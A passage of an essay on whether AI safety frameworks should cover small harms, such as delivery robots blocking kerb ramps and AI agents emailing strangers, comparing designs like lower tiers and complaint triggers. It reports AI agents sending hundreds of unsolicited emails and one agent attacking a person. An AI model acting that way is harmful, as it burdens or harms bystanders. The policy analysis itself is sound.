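In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad form of the second premise. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", on which it is a branch of safety engineering. They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but often behave as though the catastrophic one were true.

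The two philosophers ask which definition of the phrase would be best, rather than how people use it. They judge each definition by whether it explains why existing safety research forms a single field and whether it would help reduce harm.

On the first test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, such as attempts to make them resist attacks or to understand their inner workings. This work would be useful even if no catastrophe were possible. A language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that if researchers justified studying today's models as practice for more dangerous ones, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety.

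For the second test, they imagine three research communities. In one, people rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and policymakers consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The other two automatically give low priority to projects that aren't about catastrophe or don't use engineering methods. The first community should prevent the most harm, because the others neglect some good projects.

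This comparison is less convincing, because the first community does better almost by definition. Real funders don't know how much harm each project will prevent. A funder with good reason to think that catastrophe research is usually the most valuable might do better to stick to it than to compare a kerb-ramp sensor with a study of deceptive AI. Similarly, a cancer charity isn't wrong to decline to fund research on broken ankles. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that catastrophe research would still get priority under their definition whenever it deserved it. Their most important claim is that it probably doesn't deserve priority over other work, but they offer little evidence for this suspicion.

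Even if they are right, their definition would make blocked ramps an AI safety topic without showing that anyone should spend time on them. Some of the harms also have little to do with AI. For example, electric taxis with human drivers would also beep if they reversed into the Santa Monica charging lots all night.

### A line at irreversible loss

The case for limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks is that people can learn from less severe harms and correct them. Chicago can let robots onto its pavements, find that they block the ramps, and move them. Aviation became safer in much the same way, as investigators learned from earlier crashes. On the scale in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a catastrophic risk affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, while an existential risk allows none. Nobody can learn from extinction, so people who want to prevent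 it have to act before the first incident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes this case for dealing with such risks "before it's too late".

A field devoted to irreversible losses would need its own methods, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and would have much less use for records of complaints. This seems a principled reason to treat some harms separately, which casts doubt on the third premise.

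Some safety frameworks partly follow this principle. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has almost the same conditions as OpenAI's, including that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. But irreversibility alone doesn't explain where the frameworks draw the line. The death of several thousand people, which meets OpenAI's threshold, would be horrific, but humanity would recover. If those deaths count because they can't be undone, then so does the death of one person hit by a bus. The frameworks therefore also depend on the size of the harm, which is a matter of degree.

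That doesn't make the line arbitrary, since a minimum driving age also divides a gradual scale. A thirty-second delay is far below any sensible threshold for catastrophe, though whether enough delays could ever reach it depends on whether harms to different people add up. The third premise therefore looks false as stated. A weaker version still holds, which is that irreversible losses deserve special treatment but don't justify ignoring other harms.

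*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It notes that some definitions leave out lesser harms to keep the analysis focused, and asks who should decide which hazards count. Under the voluntary frameworks, the developer decides and bystanders have no say. Few people would call unlawful surveillance trivial, yet the frameworks put less emphasis on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

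### Courts, permits, complaint lines and standards

The main objection to the fourth premise is that society already has a sensible division of labour. Cities know their own streets, courts can order a company to stop, and both answer to the public in a way that a company's safety team does not. An expert in detecting deception in language models probably has no special insight into how robots should share a pavement. The frontier frameworks also don't bind Starship, Serve or Coco, so adding obstruction to Anthropic's policy would not affect their robots.

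But each of these institutions has limits. Courts are slow. Santa Monica residents waited about 20 months after charging began for an order against the night work, and the appeal court paused the order 18 days later. City permits are local, so Glendale's moratorium doesn't apply in Chicago. Permits for using the pavement also can't control an AI agent running on a rented server. Product standards mostly deal with injuries. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics in 2026, write that existing standards approach safety mechanically and aim to prevent forceful collisions.

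Complaint lines receive reports of very few nuisances. Ofcom estimated that people in Britain received 1.5 billion silent calls a year, plus 200 million abandoned calls, in which they hear a recorded message because no one is free to talk. It received only 44,900 complaints in the year to October 2015, according to *Loud action on silent and abandoned calls* (2016) by the DMA, a trade body for marketers. That is about one complaint for every 38,000 calls. People may complain more readily about robots, because they can see and often identify them, but Chicago's complaint line probably receives reports of only a small share of the blocked ramps.

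Ofcom's response to this problem also counts against the fourth premise. The regulator acted without waiting for more complaints. Its *Review of how we use our persistent misuse powers* sets out to estimate the harm from wasted time, intrusion, annoyance and distress, so that it can decide how strict to be. An ordinary public body can measure small harms if that is part of its job. A city could measure them on its pavements, which may be a better remedy than handing the problem to AI developers.

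Agents are harder for existing institutions to deal with. Ofcom can trace a call through the phone network and hold a company responsible for calls made by a call centre it hired. Nobody has an equally reliable way to trace an agent, as Scott Shambaugh found after one attacked him. Governments are not well prepared either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

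An AI developer may be the only party that can see that one account is writing to thousands of strangers, and it can cut that account off, unless the operator runs a freely available model on their own computer. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for agents than for robots.

### Whether small harms take attention from large ones

The dilution objection to the fifth premise is that a safety team that works on unwanted email has less time to study whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is plausible because safety teams are small compared with the problems they work on, but there is little direct evidence of how much dilution would occur.

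Most of the evidence concerns the opposite worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

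The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* discussed this result favorably, but a commenter pointed out that it might not hold in reverse, and that thinking about present harms might make people care less about catastrophe. The same experimental design could test this, because one group read only about present harms.

A clear answer about public opinion would not settle the matter, because the dilution objection is about staff, money and political attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave these questions open. The remaining evidence is largely testimony, and neither of the two views in the blog post is backed by measurements. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the post, said he had been wrong to think that catastrophe distracts from present harms. In his view, campaigners on each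 issue had often benefited from the other group's policy work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The post's author replies that concerns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the American administration that catastrophic risk has become harder to discuss.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction caused hype and investment in AI, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Similarly, anyone who raises the dilution objection should show that attention to small harms caused the slow progress on large ones.

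The nearest thing to evidence about institutions is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their count, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that ethics research takes little of safety researchers' time, because different people mostly do it. But the two groups might still compete for the same grants, and co-authorship can't show whether they would prevent more harm by working together.

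Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping" argument against ethics research, which is that engineers can't easily act on a demand for justice or inclusivity. An instruction not to be a nuisance would have the same problem. But specific rules such as "don't wait on a kerb ramp" and "don't write again to someone who has asked you to stop" are much easier to build into a machine, so engineers may find small harms easier to address than many larger social ones.

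### Box-ticking, data and trust

Wider frameworks could also produce a lot of paperwork and little safety, though Kasirzadeh (2025) expects them to reduce "compliance theatre". In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, she argues that a broad definition of AI safety would make companies meet measurable standards instead of drafting speculative promises about doomsday.

Ofcom's experience is a reason for caution about numerical limits. Under an earlier policy, Ofcom told call centres to keep abandoned calls to no more than 3% of their live calls in any 24 hours. The industry came to treat the figure as a safe harbour, a level below which it would not get into trouble. Ofcom eventually removed it and accepted that this might be expensive for callers, according to DMA's *Ofcom removes 3% 'safe harbour' for abandoned calls*. A robot company allowed a certain number of blocked ramps might likewise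 stop trying to reduce them once it met the limit.

Including these harms in safety frameworks would probably produce better data about them. If developers had to count unwanted messages and complaints, outsiders could tell whether the problem was growing. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation. It would help most where the same fault could later cause more serious harm.

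There is less evidence on public trust. Kasirzadeh argues that visible short-term benefits could help sustain support for work on existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support. They argue, partly from tests of different messages, that public concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health. But those are much bigger worries than a blocked pavement, and concern about AI is different from trust in the people who manage its risks. A company that published detailed figures on blocked ramps but said little about dangerous models might even lose trust.

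Nobody has shown whether the fifth premise holds in general. Counting complaints could take one person a few days a month, while a full safety assessment of every product for every kind of annoyance could occupy a whole team.

### Who neglects these harms

Calling these harms neglected requires some care. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that safety research was much broader than its public image. It sorted the risks into eight types, the most common being noise and outliers, where a system fails on messy or unusual data. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

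Part of this breadth comes from the search method. The search terms included words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so the results include many papers on robust classification that some catastrophe researchers would not count as AI safety. The search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The review is still good evidence that a large body of research published under the name of safety is about ordinary failures.

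AI safety research can be broad and still overlook nuisance. None of the eight types in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is nuisance or obstruction, and the review found relatively little real-world testing of embodied AI. However, they excluded papers whose findings applied only to one narrow use of AI. That rule could have removed studies of pavement robots, so the absence of such studies is weak evidence that researchers ignore these robots.

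Delivery robots get plenty of attention outside AI safety, and more press than most public problems of this size. Chicago has a pilot programme, a complaint category and a petition with thousands of signatures, and journalists covered two broken bus shelters in detail.

Two forum posts from 2026 nevertheless describe the safety of physical AI as neglected or underexplored. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* is about robot foundation models, large AI models that turn an instruction like "tidy the kitchen" into movements. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build them, and the institute knows of almost no funding dedicated to their safety. The institute was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress this gap, but the gap is very large.

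The institute sets aside failures such as freezing because developers will have to fix them before anyone buys the robots. This reasoning works for a robot that freezes in its owner's kitchen, but less well for a delivery robot that freezes on a kerb ramp, where the customer's meal may arrive a minute late but a stranger is stuck in the road. The company has less commercial reason to fix a fault that mainly affects people who aren't paying.

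In the other post, Alt and colleagues focus on large or irreversible dangers, such as robots that build copies of themselves. They argue that there is a gap in physical AI safety, since catastrophe research has mostly studied language models and robot standards mostly prevent collisions. Neither post proposes filling this gap with work on nuisance.

AI safety frameworks neglect nuisance by delivery robots, but cities and journalists do pay attention to it. Nobody publishes good figures on how often it happens. Pestering by AI agents can more fairly be called neglected, because it has no permit system or complaint line of its own.

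### Four designs and one case

A developer that accepted some of the argument could respond in several ways. The AI Village emails are a good test of these responses because several of the agents ran on Anthropic's models and Sage operated them openly. The emails came in two bursts, one of about 300 attempts in the autumn and another at Christmas, so a developer would have had time to act in between. The table shows what would probably have happened under each response.

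| Design | The AI Village emails | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the safety framework alone | Sage stops them on 26 December, after complaints | Nobody |
| Write a separate deployment framework | Sage has to approve emails to strangers before the agents send them | Product and policy staff |
| Add a lower tier to the safety framework | Staff log the emails and review them later | The safety team |
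| Add a trigger | The autumn emails prompt a check before Christmas | Whoever investigates, but only after the trigger is reached |

The framework stayed as it was, and the result wasn't a disaster. Sage changed its instructions the day after Rob Pike complained, which took none of the safety team's time. But that outcome depended on a responsible operator and some famous recipients. A developer that chooses this option could at least take a page or two to explain which of its criteria each excluded harm fails to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends such an explanation.

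A deployment framework would be a separate public document about products in everyday use. It could require an operator's approval before an agent writes to strangers in bulk, give bystanders a way to complain, and commit the developer to publishing the number of complaints. Robot companies could write one too, whereas a frontier framework is of little use to them. The main risk is that a deployment framework would be taken less seriously than a frontier framework. Developers already have usage policies that few people outside the company can check, and another one would achieve little without published figures or an outside review.

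The World Internet Conference report contains a possible model for a lower tier. It counts agents and embodied AI as frontier AI, and sorts situations by how urgent they are and how bad the consequences could be. Situations that are low on both get routine management, but a large expansion in use or a cluster of similar incidents should prompt a fresh assessment. The report deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, which avoids creating a safe harbour but also means a company could decide that 300 emails aren't a cluster. A lower tier would bring small harms under the same reporting as large ones, but it would also cause the most dilution, since the same team would handle both.

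A trigger would require an investigation once a harm passed a set level, such as 100 unsolicited emails from one operator in eight weeks (an invented number). The 300 attempts in the autumn would have easily passed that level, and somebody might have asked Sage to change its instructions well before Christmas. But only a few dozen of those emails arrived, so a trigger that counted deliveries would have missed them. One that counted objections might have missed them too, because people often ignore unwanted email.

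A trigger could instead be based on cumulative burden. At a minute each, the acts of kindness recorded by Christmas Day took up about 2.6 hours. AI Village alone would not have reached a trigger set at 1,000 hours, but about 380 operators doing the same thing would have reached it together, even if each stayed below the limit for a single operator. A trigger based on the rate of complaints per thousand emails can catch one careless operator, but a company could double its number of agents, and the annoyance they cause, without changing the rate.

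The best choice for agents is probably a deployment framework with both kinds of trigger. Product staff would handle most cases, so the catastrophe team would lose little time. Product staff could still pass on the rare case, such as the attack on Shambaugh, that might share a cause with something worse. For delivery robots, a city could write similar triggers into its permits, based on blocked ramps per thousand trips and total minutes blocked per month. Both sets of limits would have to cover everything an operator controls, as Ofcom's rules can cover calls from a call centre that a company has hired. Otherwise, an operator whose agents were close to the limit could open a second account.
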